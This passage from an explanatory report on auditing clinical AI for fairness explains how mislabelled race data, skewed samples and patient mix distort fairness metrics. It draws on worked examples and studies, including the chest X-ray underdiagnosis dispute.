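recorded gap = (p + q − 1) × real gap.

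Because p and q can't exceed 1, the recorded gap can't be larger than the real one. This holds only if, within each real group, the model does equally well for people with right and wrong labels.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with a disease are Black, and the records have the error rates found in the comparison with patients' own reports. They correctly identify 70.9% of the Black patients and wrongly list 1.2% of the others as Black. Then about 94% of the people recorded as Black are Black (p), and about 93% of those recorded as not Black are not (q). With these error rates, a true gap of 15 points between the groups would be measured as about 13.

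Labeling errors distort the measured gap more when a group is small. If only 10 of the 1,000 people are American Indian, and the records label eight of them correctly but also mislabel five others as American Indian, more than a third of the recorded group doesn't belong in it. A true 15-point gap would then appear to be about 9 points.

Wrong group labels can enlarge the measured gap between groups when the errors depend on something that also affects the model's performance. Suppose a speech model finds 80% of cases among White patients and among Hispanic patients without an accent, but only 60% among Hispanic patients with an accent. If half the Hispanic patients have an accent, the real rate for Hispanic patients is 70% and the gap is 10 points. If clerks record everyone without an accent as White, the rate for the recorded Hispanic group is 60% and the measured gap is 20 points.

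Real records show that wrong group labels can make a group's measured rate too high or too low. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* examined rates of severe complications in pregnancy and childbirth in Florida. Across the state, wrong labels made little difference to most groups' rates, but they inflated the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women. At the hospital level, they appeared to lower the rates for White, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander women, with the largest effect for Hispanic women. Labels that are accurate enough for a whole state may therefore be too inaccurate for an audit of one hospital.

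### Which groups researchers compare

Even accurate group labels don't help an audit if they leave out the people whom the model serves badly. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed how 73 healthcare AI papers from 2020 to 2024 defined their groups. Of these papers, 90% used demographic characteristics, most often sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%) and age (36%). Only 19% used socio-economic characteristics such as insurance, 14% used clinical ones, and 5% used technical or institutional ones such as the make of scanner. None used disability or limited English proficiency.

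The researchers also asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford's health system was considering. The interviews identified 11 groups at risk, most of which a standard audit would not examine. One tool predicts which repeat blood tests are unnecessary, and a doctor worried about dialysis patients, whose results fluctuate. Another screens ECGs for a rare heart condition, and a developer pointed out that a healthy young Black athlete's ECG can resemble the disease. The third predicts hospital readmission, and patients and a clinician mentioned people with limited English.

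These are expectations, and nobody measured whether the tools actually did worse for these groups. The review is also narrow, covering only papers from one database that contain the phrase "bias mitigation". Still, Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation of a breast cancer screening system that performed equally well across race, ethnicity and age but worse for certain imaging and pathology subgroups. Asking clinicians and patients where they expect a model to fail is an easy way to find such groups before choosing the labels.

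### Questions to ask about each variable

Auditors can put the same four questions to every outcome and group label:

1. What does it stand for? *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* recommends asking whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. Auditors can compare it with another measure of the same thing, but Coston and colleagues warn that the second measure may have similar flaws. Cost and number of appointments might agree closely, for instance, because both depend on access to care.
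2. Who recorded it, and for what purpose? A diagnosis entered to justify a bill may differ from one made by a researcher who examined every patient. For race, auditors can ask a sample of patients directly and estimate how often the record is wrong in each group.
3. For whom is it missing? Auditors need to count missing values by group. For an outcome that depends on a test, they also need to compare how often doctors tested equally ill members of each group.
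4. Does it mean the same thing in every group? Perets and colleagues describe a study of pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. For a given reading, real oxygen levels varied more in Black patients than in Hispanic, Asian or White patients, because the devices work differently on different skin. If auditors define low oxygen by the clip's reading, they may count some Black patients with dangerously low oxygen as healthy. A blood test is more accurate, but its results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered one.

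## Working out which fairness measures a skewed sample distorts

A dataset that lacks some kinds of people can produce wrong rates even if every outcome and group label is correct. It may distort only some rates, and which ones depends on what determines who gets into the dataset. Auditors can therefore work out much of the distortion before they calculate anything.

### Comparing the four cells of the table

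An audit's table has four cells: flagged cases, missed cases, flagged non-cases (false alarms) and correctly unflagged non-cases. Each of the four rates compares two of them. The true positive rate, for instance, compares flagged cases with missed ones. Within any one group, Bayes' rule gives

rate in the dataset = rate in the population × P(S = 1 | flagged case) / P(S = 1 | any case).

The fraction equals 1 when flagged and missed cases are equally likely to get into the dataset, and the measured true positive rate is then correct apart from chance. If flagged cases are more likely to get in, the dataset overstates the rate. The other three rates have similar conditions:

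- The false positive rate is correct if false alarms are as likely to get in as correctly unflagged non-cases.
- The positive predictive value is correct if flagged cases are as likely to get in as false alarms.
- The false omission rate is correct if missed cases are as likely to get in as correctly unflagged non-cases.

These conditions hold for any model, however good or bad it is.

### From group-only selection to the worst case

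Selecting visits by group alone does not distort the rates within each group. Suppose a developer records extra visits from a small ethnic group and picks them at random. Visits in all four cells of the group's confusion matrix have the same chance of being included, so all four rates are correct. Only figures that pool the groups change, such as the model's overall accuracy.

Selection by outcome alone occurs when researchers recruit, say, 500 people with depression and 500 without, choosing at random within each category. Flagged and missed cases are equally likely to get in, and so are the two kinds of non-case, so the true and false positive rates are correct. The other two rates compare cases with non-cases and are therefore wrong. If cases are k times as likely as non-cases to get in, then for both rates

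odds in the dataset = k × odds in the population,

where the odds are a share divided by one minus that share. Because k is the same for every group, equal predictive values remain equal. A real gap changes size but not direction.

When selection depends on patients' characteristics, such as how far they live from a hospital, all four rates can be wrong, because each cell contains a different mix of patients. This happened in the first depression example, where the dataset contained too many of group B's frequent visitors.

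Selection can also depend on both the outcome and the group. The true and false positive rates are still correct, but each group has its own k, so equal predictive values will look unequal. If selection depends on the outcome and on characteristics, auditors can't rely on any of the rates.

| What selection depends on | True and false positive rates | Positive predictive value, false omission rate | Calibration |
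|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Outcome | Correct | Wrong, but equal rates stay equal | Wrong, by the same factor k in every group |
| Characteristics, with or without group | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Correct only if the score already reflects what the characteristics reveal about the outcome |
| Outcome and group | Correct | Wrong, and can show a false gap | Wrong, by a different factor in each group |
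| Outcome and characteristics | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

### When calibration carries over

The calibration column needs its own derivation. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give an exact condition for a calibrated score to stay calibrated after selection. With R for the predicted risk, it follows from

E[Y | R, S = 1] = E[Y | R] + Cov(Y, S | R) / P(S = 1 | R).

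The last term is zero if, among people with the same predicted risk, cases and non-cases are equally likely to enter the sample. This holds when selection depends only on the score or on information the score fully accounts for, but not when it depends on information about the outcome that the score lacks.

The evidence comes from online advertising. A Microsoft model predicts whether an advertisement is relevant to a search, and other software then filters the advertisements before an auction. Across all the advertisements, the predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Among those left after filtering, they were off by about 8 points, although the model was unchanged. Nearly all of the difference arose among advertisements with similar scores. In a simulation on public data from the company Criteo, the calibration gap was roughly ten times as large when the selecting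 program had information that the scoring model lacked.

The same can happen in a clinic. A doctor deciding whom to refer may notice that a patient looks pale, while a model may have only laboratory values. If the audit data consists of referred patients, those patients will be sicker than people outside the dataset with the same predicted risk.

A model can also fail to use information it has. Suppose it predicts a 20% risk for two kinds of patient whose real risks are 10% and 30%. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the prediction looks perfectly calibrated. But if 80% of such patients in the target population are the higher-risk kind, the real frequency of the outcome across both kinds is 26%.

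### Comparison with the results for ideal predictors

Pfohl and colleagues analysed the same kinds of selection with causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which variables influence which. They asked a slightly different question: if a model makes the best possible predictions for the selected patients, what will be true of it in the whole population?

For models that take each patient's group as an input, the results match the calibration column. When selection depends on characteristics, group or both, the ideal model remains calibrated for every group. When selection depends only on the outcome, the model is miscalibrated, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in each group. When selection depends on the outcome together with characteristics or group, the model may be miscalibrated, and a given score may correspond to different risks in different groups.

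They also examined whether cases in different groups have the same distribution of scores, and likewise for non-cases, which would make the true and false positive rates equal across groups at every threshold. The ideal model guarantees this only in one special setting, and selection by outcome alone does not guarantee it elsewhere. With such selection, the dataset still gives the correct rates, as shown in the table above, but those rates can differ between groups because an ideal model can have unequal rates even in representative data.

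A small simulation agreed with the theory. One selection rule put 80% of cases and 40% of non-cases into the training data. A predicted risk of 50% then corresponds to a real risk of 33% in either group, by the odds formula. Another rule selected 80% of non-cases, but 50% of cases in one group and 25% in the other. A predicted risk of 50% then corresponds to a real risk of 62% in the first group and 76% in the second.

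Pfohl and colleagues note that these results are limited to ideal predictors. A real model that fits the data poorly may be miscalibrated after selection by characteristics, even where an ideal predictor would not be.

### A false gap in the false omission rate

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in two groups, A and B, and 10% of each group has the disease. Group A's data is a random sample. Members of group B tend to see a doctor only when they are ill, so 30% of the group B patients in the dataset have the disease. For now, suppose that all the sick members of group B are equally likely to appear in the dataset.

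| Per 1,000 patients in the dataset | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 300 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 60 |
| Correctly unflagged non-cases | 810 | 630 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False omission rate | 20/830 = 2.4% | 60/690 = 8.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 240/310 = 77% |

Dividing group A's false omission rate by group B's, as in the conversation audit, gives 0.28. That is far below the limit of 0.8, so the model seems badly unfair to group B, although it treats both groups alike. The positive predictive value suggests that the model is unfair to group A instead, because flags seem much more reliable for group B. If an auditor reported only one of these measures, the choice would determine which group appeared disadvantaged.

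Much less selection than this is enough to cross the limit. In this example, the ratio falls below 0.8 once group B's prevalence in the dataset exceeds about 12.3%, which happens if its sick members are 26% more likely to be included than its healthy ones. Liu and colleagues note that hospital datasets tend to over-sample sicker people, so a difference of that size between two groups would not be surprising.

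Selection by illness probably distorts the true positive rate too, because severely ill people are more likely to see a doctor than mildly ill ones. Suppose half of group B's cases are severe, and the model flags 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones, which again averages 80%. If severe cases are three times as likely as mild ones to get into the dataset, the measured true positive rate rises to 87.5%. The audit would then show the model finding a larger share of group B's cases than of group A's, while the false omission rate, now 5.6%, would still make the model look worse for group B.

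In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) looked for the worst errors that selection and other data faults could cause in fairness measures. They used 14 benchmark datasets on subjects such as lending, criminal justice and university admissions. Predictive parity, which compares positive predictive values, was more fragile than comparisons of false positive or false negative rates. Demographic parity, which compares only the share of people flagged in each group, was the least fragile. But even the gap in true or false positive rates could reach 100 percentage points on one dataset, with 5% of outcomes mislabelled and 5% of the population missing.

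### The five flags in the conversation audit

Five of the seven disparities that Ferracane and Konam reported were based on the ratio of false omission rates. The equal opportunity ratios in those five comparisons were between 0.94 and 0.99, which looks nearly equal. Differences in prevalence could therefore explain these five disparities.

Other results in the audit show how strongly prevalence can affect the false omission rate. For Objective utterances, nursing home residents had an equal opportunity ratio of 1.00 compared with people living at home, but a false omission rate ratio of 2.35. The most likely explanation is that Objective utterances were less than half as common in the residents' conversations.

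But the equal opportunity ratio can also hide a real problem. Suppose a model finds 95% of the advantaged group's cases and 90% of the other group's. The ratio is 0.95, well within the limits, although the model misses the other group's cases twice as often. The ratio falls below 0.8 only when the other group's true positive rate is under 76%, and by then the model misses that group's cases almost five times as often.

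To see whether missed utterances could explain the five flags, it helps to write the false omission rate as odds:

odds = (1 − true positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate) × odds of being a case.

If prevalence and false positive rates are about the same in both groups, one group can have a higher false omission rate only if the model misses a larger share of its cases. The published equal opportunity ratios then show how high the advantaged group's true positive rate would have to be for missed utterances alone to produce each flag.

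| Class | Disadvantaged group | Equal opportunity ratio | False omission rate, relative to the advantaged group | True positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Asian patients | 0.97 | 1.45 times | about 94% |
| Plan | Hispanic women | 0.95 | 1.41 times | about 89% |
| Plan | Incarcerated patients | 0.95 | 1.41 times | about 89% |
| Objective | Uninsured patients | 0.94 | 1.49 times | about 89% |
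| Objective | Adults over 64 | 0.99 | 1.45 times | about 98% |

Ferracane and Konam published ratios between groups but not the true positive rates themselves, and the model's F1 score of 24.5 for Plan is consistent with very different rates. A model would have that score if it found 94% of Plan utterances with a positive predictive value of 14%, or if it found half of them with a value of 16%. Missed utterances could account for the whole flag for Asian patients in the first case but very little of it in the second, where prevalence would have to explain most of the rest. The flag for older adults is the hardest to attribute to missed utterances, since that explanation would require a model that missed almost none.

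Ferracane and Konam preferred the false omission rate to the false negative rate (the share of cases missed) because the false omission rate starts from the model's output, which a user can see, rather than from the truth, which the user usually doesn't know. That makes it a sensible measure for someone deciding whether to trust the software when it leaves an utterance out. But auditors have the correct labels, so they can report both rates. A ratio of false negative rates would have revealed any large difference in missed utterances, and selection by outcome would not have distorted it.

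### Why a held-out test doesn't reveal the problem

Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training. If they split one dataset at random, the training and test cases have passed through the same filters. Both come from P(X, Y, A | S = 1), so the test measures how the model performs on new cases from that distribution. It can detect whether the model has memorized its training cases, but not whether it fails on people the filters exclude.

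Ferracane and Konam's audit used conversations from the same collection as the training data, so patients who were scarce in one were probably just as scarce in the other. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that trains a model on past loans and checks its fairness on held-out loans. The bank has repayment data only for applicants it approved, so it learns little from the check about the applicants it used to reject.

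Developers can make a model less fair by adjusting it to pass such a test. In the second depression example, the model finds 68% of depressed patients in both groups, but the audit shows 77% for group A and 59% for group B. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold for group B until the model flags 90% of that group's depressed frequent visitors and 71% of its depressed rare visitors. The audit now shows 77% for both groups. But in the target population, the model finds 82% of group B's cases and still only 68% of group A's. The adjustment has created a real gap of 14 points and probably more false alarms for group B.

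In that example, the error happens to help group B's patients with depression. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied the more worrying case in which a biased policy has already decided whose outcomes get into the data. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted to be fair on such data continues the policy's injustice against the same groups. They illustrated this with records of Stop, Question, and Frisk, a police street-search policy.

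Thresholds based on predicted risk have a similar problem. In the earlier example with 10% prevalence, suppose developers calibrate a risk score separately for each group. Because the sample over-represents sick members of group B, a score of 20% for a group B patient corresponds to a real risk of only about 6%. A clinic that treats everyone above 20% would treat group B's patients at much lower real risk than group A's. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested several training methods on benchmark datasets whose prevalence differed between training and use. The gap between the groups' average prediction errors widened with every method.

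### How large the errors get in simulations

People outside a real dataset usually have no recorded outcomes, so researchers rely on simulations to measure these errors. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues simulated datasets of 25,000 people each, divided into two groups. Cases and non-cases each consisted of two, four or eight overlapping clusters of people with similar characteristics. The researchers then changed how common each cluster was in the labelled part of the data, separately for cases and non-cases, so selection depended on both outcome and characteristics, as in the last row of the table of selection types.

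They measured the strength of selection by how well an ideal classifier could tell the skewed data from the unskewed data. With the weakest selection, this classifier's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.6, barely better than guessing. The average error in the uncorrected gaps grew with the strength of selection, reaching the 25 to 40 percentage points mentioned earlier. For comparison, in the conversation audit, an average odds difference of 0.1, or 10 points, counted as a disparity.

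The errors affected gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values, as expected from the table for this kind of selection. They also appeared when one group made up only 5% of the labelled cases.

Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared selected patients directly with those left out. They made the selections themselves, using one artificial dataset and two real ones, so they knew everyone's outcome. The real datasets were Mexican COVID-19 records covering 20,352 people and a US health survey of 70,692 respondents, in which the models had to predict diabetes. They left out between 5% and 40% of patients each time.

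The researchers tested three methods designed to correct for selection, and measured performance by AUC.

| Dataset | What selection depended on | Average gap between selected and non-selected patients |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Outcome and characteristics | 43–56% |
| Diabetes | Characteristics | 15–33% |
| COVID-19 | Characteristics | 5–8% |

In the artificial data, the models were nearly perfect for selected patients and close to guessing for the others. But the selection rule divided patients into two regions by their characteristics, and admitted only healthy patients from one and only sick patients from the other. A patient's region therefore indicated the correct outcome for selected patients and the wrong one for the rest. Few real selection rules would be this extreme, so the results for diabetes and COVID-19 are probably a better guide to ordinary selection by characteristics.

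An uncorrected model's overall performance fell much less, because most people in the population resembled those in the study. In the artificial data, the model performed over 7% worse on average, and 22% worse at most, on the whole population than on patients like those selected. The average drops were 3% for diabetes and 2% for COVID-19. An overall figure can therefore look acceptable even when the model works badly for the people who were left out. Chauhan and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but a group with many non-selected patients would bear more of that loss.

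Selection sometimes did no harm, because leaving patients out of training makes no difference if they are easy to classify and the model already puts them on the correct side of its threshold. Chauhan and colleagues say that developers can easily recognize this situation by checking whether an uncorrected model does better on the target population than on the study population. But that check requires outcomes for the patients who were left out, which an auditor with a convenience dataset doesn't have.

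## Deciding whether a gap comes from the model or from the mix of patients

Even in a perfectly representative dataset, a gap between groups can come from the mix of patients rather than a fault in the model. Groups differ in age, how ill they are and why they see a doctor. These differences can produce unequal error rates even when no model could make better predictions from the same information.

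### Unequal results from the best possible model

Suppose a model correctly predicts each patient's risk of a disease, which is either 20% or 60%. The model flags anyone whose risk is above 50%. Half of group A's patients have a 60% risk, but only a fifth of group B's do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Cases flagged | 300 | 120 |
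| Cases missed | 100 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The model misses more than half of group B's cases because most of them occur in low-risk patients. To close the gap, developers would need new information about patients, such as another test, or a different threshold for each group.

*Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* found a similar pattern in real results from a model that looks for obstructed airflow in chest X-rays. The model's true positive rate was 32 percentage points lower for Asian patients than for White patients, and its false positive rate was 14 points lower. Obstruction was also less common among the Asian patients, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

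Pfohl and colleagues classify differences between groups by what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the groups have different characteristics, but the same characteristics always carry the same risk:

P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X).

For example, one group may be older and smoke more, while a 70-year-old smoker with a given blood pressure has the same risk of a heart attack in either group. The table above is another example.

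Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it:

P(X | Y, A) = P(X | Y).

An enlarged heart may be an example. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports it in 18.3% of Black patients, 12.9% of Asian patients and 11.5% of White patients. If it looks the same on every group's X-rays, a model that doesn't take the patient's group as an input will have equal true and false positive rates across the groups, but its positive predictive values will differ because prevalence differs.

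Real groups can differ in both ways at once, or in ways that violate both conditions. Ideal prediction did not guarantee equal performance on every measure in any of the settings that Pfohl and colleagues examined.

### Comparing a group with similar patients

Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled evaluation" to test whether a particular difference between groups explains a gap. It has four steps:

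1. Choose a control variable, C, such as the type of visit.
2. Calculate the model's performance for group a.
3. Weight every case in the dataset, including the group's own, in proportion to P(A = a | C), which is the group's share of all cases with the same value of C. The weighted dataset then has the same mix of visits as the group.
4. Calculate the model's performance on the weighted dataset and subtract it from the group's.

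A difference of zero means the model does as well for the group as for everyone in the dataset with the same mix of visits.

Suppose an AI scribe makes errors in 10% of notes on scheduled visits and 30% of notes on emergency visits, in both groups.

| | Scheduled visits | Emergency visits | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's visits | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Group A's notes with errors | 60 | 60 | 120 (15%) |
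| Group B's visits | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Group B's notes with errors | 5 | 45 | 50 (25%) |

Group B makes 50 of the 650 scheduled visits, so each of those gets a weight of 50/650. Each emergency visit gets a weight of 150/350. The weighted dataset is then 25% scheduled visits and 75% emergency visits, like group B's own visits, and its error rate is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%.

This equals group B's error rate, so visit type explains the whole 10-point gap.

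Suppose the scribe makes errors in 60 of group B's emergency notes instead of 45. Group B's error rate rises to 32.5%. The error rate for all emergency visits rises to 120/350, or 34.3%, and the weighted rate rises to 28.2%. The controlled difference is therefore 4.3 percentage points.

This understates the difference between the two groups, because group B's visits are counted on both sides of the comparison. If the auditors weight only group A's visits to match group B's mix, they get 25%, and the difference is 7.5 points. The raw gap between groups A and B is 17.5 points, so visit type accounts for the other 10.

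Weighting keeps every visit in the audit, whereas Ferracane and Konam left out whole specialties. But weighting works only if both groups have visits of each type. If only group B made emergency visits, the method would compare those visits with themselves and find no difference, however badly the scribe did on them.

Pfohl and colleagues point out that when a model's input reveals a person's group, controlling for the input makes any gap between groups seem explained. This problem can affect an entire evaluation and could arise with voice recordings, so auditors should control for a few chosen variables instead of everything in the recording.

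### Simulations, census data and badly fitted models

Pfohl and colleagues' simulations largely matched their theory. For models that did not use group as an input, controlling for the input removed the performance differences only under covariate shift or when the input revealed the group. Controlling for the outcome removed them only under label shift.

They then trained two kinds of model on data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. One predicted whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, and the other whether the person had public health insurance. Differences in the recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for public insurance. For public insurance, they generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same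 recorded characteristics apparently had different chances of having public insurance depending on their race or ethnicity.

A third option is to control for the predicted risk itself. This explains the differences if the model makes the best possible use of both the characteristics and the group. However, Pfohl and colleagues warn that badly fitted models with severe fairness problems can also pass such tests.

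Perhaps the scribe makes errors in 30% of emergency notes only because its developers trained it on few emergency visits. A better scribe would then be possible, and group B would benefit most from it, even though the controlled difference is zero. Auditors therefore also need to ask whether the error rate for emergency visits could be reduced, for example by training the scribe on more of them.

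### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether chest X-ray models are unfair or the patients in the datasets are simply different. The argument began when Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public datasets totaling 707,626 images: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

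The models predicted the label "no finding", which means an X-ray shows no disease. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate for this label, or the share of X-rays with disease that the model labels "no finding". In the Boston data, the only set for which they had race and insurance data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

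The same groups had fewer false alarms, meaning healthy X-rays that the model called diseased. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this pattern pointed to selective underdiagnosis, because a generally less accurate model would make more errors of both kinds. They acknowledged that the labels could be biased, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. In the NIH data, underdiagnosis rates were instead highest among men and patients over 80, although the estimate for the over-80s was based on few images.

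Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data. They described three ways in which groups in the datasets could differ:

- The groups differ in characteristics such as age.
- Diseases are more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford data, 21% of X-rays of Black women under 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 9% for Black women over 40.
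- Doctors may have missed disease more often in some groups, so that the labels themselves are wrong.

Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that resampling the data or changing the thresholds can correct for the first two, but that wrong labels require someone to label the images again. They did not say that the models were fair, and they noted that the test images came from the same datasets as the training images. On such a test, an unfair model that had learned the doctors' mistakes might show no gap, and a fair model that caught disease the doctors had missed would seem to make errors.

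However, their point about wrong labels does not explain the pattern found in 2021. When a model catches disease that doctors missed, the test counts it as a false alarm, so a group whose disease doctors miss would seem to have *more* false alarms. But the groups with high underdiagnosis rates had fewer. Differences in age or in the mix of diseases are a more plausible explanation.

In a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) made a related objection. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published one reply to both letters the same year.

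#### Testing the objection

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation directly by resampling the Boston and Stanford test images so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates. They did this for "no finding" and for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

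| Measure | Dataset | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positive rate | Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| | Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, true positive rate | Stanford | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| | Boston | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

The underdiagnosis gap for Black patients disappeared in the Stanford data and shrank from 6 points to 1 in the Boston data. Because selection by outcome alone doesn't change these rates, the improvement must have come from matching age or the mix of diseases.

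But resampling did not reduce the gap in finding pleural effusions. The models still missed more of them in Black patients, by about 5 or 6 points.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images and found similar gaps. They took this as a sign that the gaps came from the test images rather than the models. But both sets of labels came from American radiologists' reports, so the models could have learned similar biases.

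*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2021 study, found evidence that models do use demographic information. It measured how accurately a second program could read patients' age, sex and race from a disease model's internal features. The more accurately the program could read them, the larger the model's fairness gaps tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and the label "no finding". Training methods that discourage models from using demographic information reduced the gaps on data from the same source as the training data. But in five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic characteristic, models that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair on other datasets.

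*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether the demographic information causes the gaps, which a correlation can't show, by erasing information about age, sex and race from the features its models used. This narrowed the underdiagnosis gaps between age groups, so at least some of those gaps probably depend on what the models learn about age.

#### Where the dispute stands

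A comparison of many models within single hospitals supports part of each side's argument. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 models, each detecting one of 13 findings in chest X-rays. It tested whether the models were worse at ranking some groups' X-rays by likelihood of disease, which AUC measures, or whether differences between groups arose only from using one threshold for everyone.

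Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but false positive rates differed significantly for 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The typical difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 points in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) had found the same pattern in a single model in their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for such comparisons.

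Groups with fewer false positives tended to have more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model found 50% of cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, and its false positive rates were 13% and 28%. Racial differences in the true positive rate were not significant within either hospital, but their direction fits the underdiagnosis that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported.

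The mix of patients explained only some of the gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age with the same X-ray view at the same hospital, the racial gap in false positive rates was still significant for 88 models. For insurance, matching on age reduced the number of models with significant gaps from 116 to 18. However, the typical insurance gap fell only from 8.9 points to 6.3, while the gap expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4 because the groups were smaller. Much of the drop in the number of significant gaps therefore reflects lost precision.

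Differences between hospitals can also create a gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from all the hospitals, 40 models had significant racial differences in AUC, but none did within either hospital.

Age seems to affect how well the models recognise disease, as well as their thresholds. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had significant differences in AUC between age groups. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise found the best performance in patients aged 40 to 64. It also found better performance for men in all three datasets it examined. Lotfinia and colleagues, however, found significant sex differences in AUC at only one hospital, mostly in favour of women.

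The gaps in error rates are real, but there is little evidence that these models read X-rays worse for one race than for another. Small differences in AUC could still exist because in Boston a racial difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned against separate thresholds, partly because they are hard to estimate for small groups and because the boundaries between racial groups are unclear.

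Resampling and matching don't change the labels, so whether the labels are biased remains an open question. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples its test images and says that any remaining differences in AUC can then be attributed to the model. That claim is too strong, because the differences could also come from wrong labels or unrecorded characteristics.

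### Finding features that could mislead a model

Auditors can control only for variables they think of, and the important ones may have nothing to do with demographics. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that searches a dataset for such variables. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it by extending *Data AUDIT* (2023), which covered only images, to text and tables.

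G-AUDIT looks for possible shortcuts, which are features that help a model guess the right answer in the dataset but may not help elsewhere. It gives each recorded feature, Z, two scores:

- Utility measures how much the feature reveals about the outcome. It is based on the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y | Z), where H measures uncertainty. The score is 0 if the feature reveals nothing and 1 if it determines the outcome.
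- Detectability measures how well a program can work out the feature from the model's input, such as an image. If the disease affects the input, the researchers train separate programs for cases and non-cases, so that the program can't guess the feature by recognising the disease.

A feature that scores high on both detectability and utility is a risk, because a model can detect it and use it to improve its predictions. In a dataset of 25,331 images of skin lesions, the year of the image and its original height and width had the highest combined scores. Their detectability was about 0.86 to 0.89, even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. These features probably indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.42) but had a utility of zero.

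The method also worked on medical notes in which doctors may have used stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the outcome than race or sex. A model that relies on specialty could still treat racial groups differently, because about 95% of the paediatric patients in these notes were Black.

To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the data, trained models on the marked data, and then reversed the mark's relationship to the outcome. For marks about as informative as the riskiest real features, AUC fell by roughly 0.2. This is a worst case because the mark was perfectly visible and the reversal was complete.

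A feature with a high score isn't necessarily misleading. In intensive care data, ventilator use was easy to detect, but it can also be a legitimate sign of severe illness. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to judge each result. G-AUDIT also can't detect unrecorded features or describe people missing from the dataset. For recorded conversations, auditors could use it to check clinic, specialty and microphone type, and then control for the riskiest features.

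### When adjusting hides harm

A gap can be unfair even when the mix of patients explains it. In the scribe example, visit type explained the whole gap between groups A and B. But suppose group B makes so many emergency visits because few family doctors accept its members' insurance. The adjusted gap is still zero, but 25% of group B's notes contain errors, compared with 15% of group A's. Unequal access to care causes this difference, and the scribe's errors add to the harm that unequal access already does.

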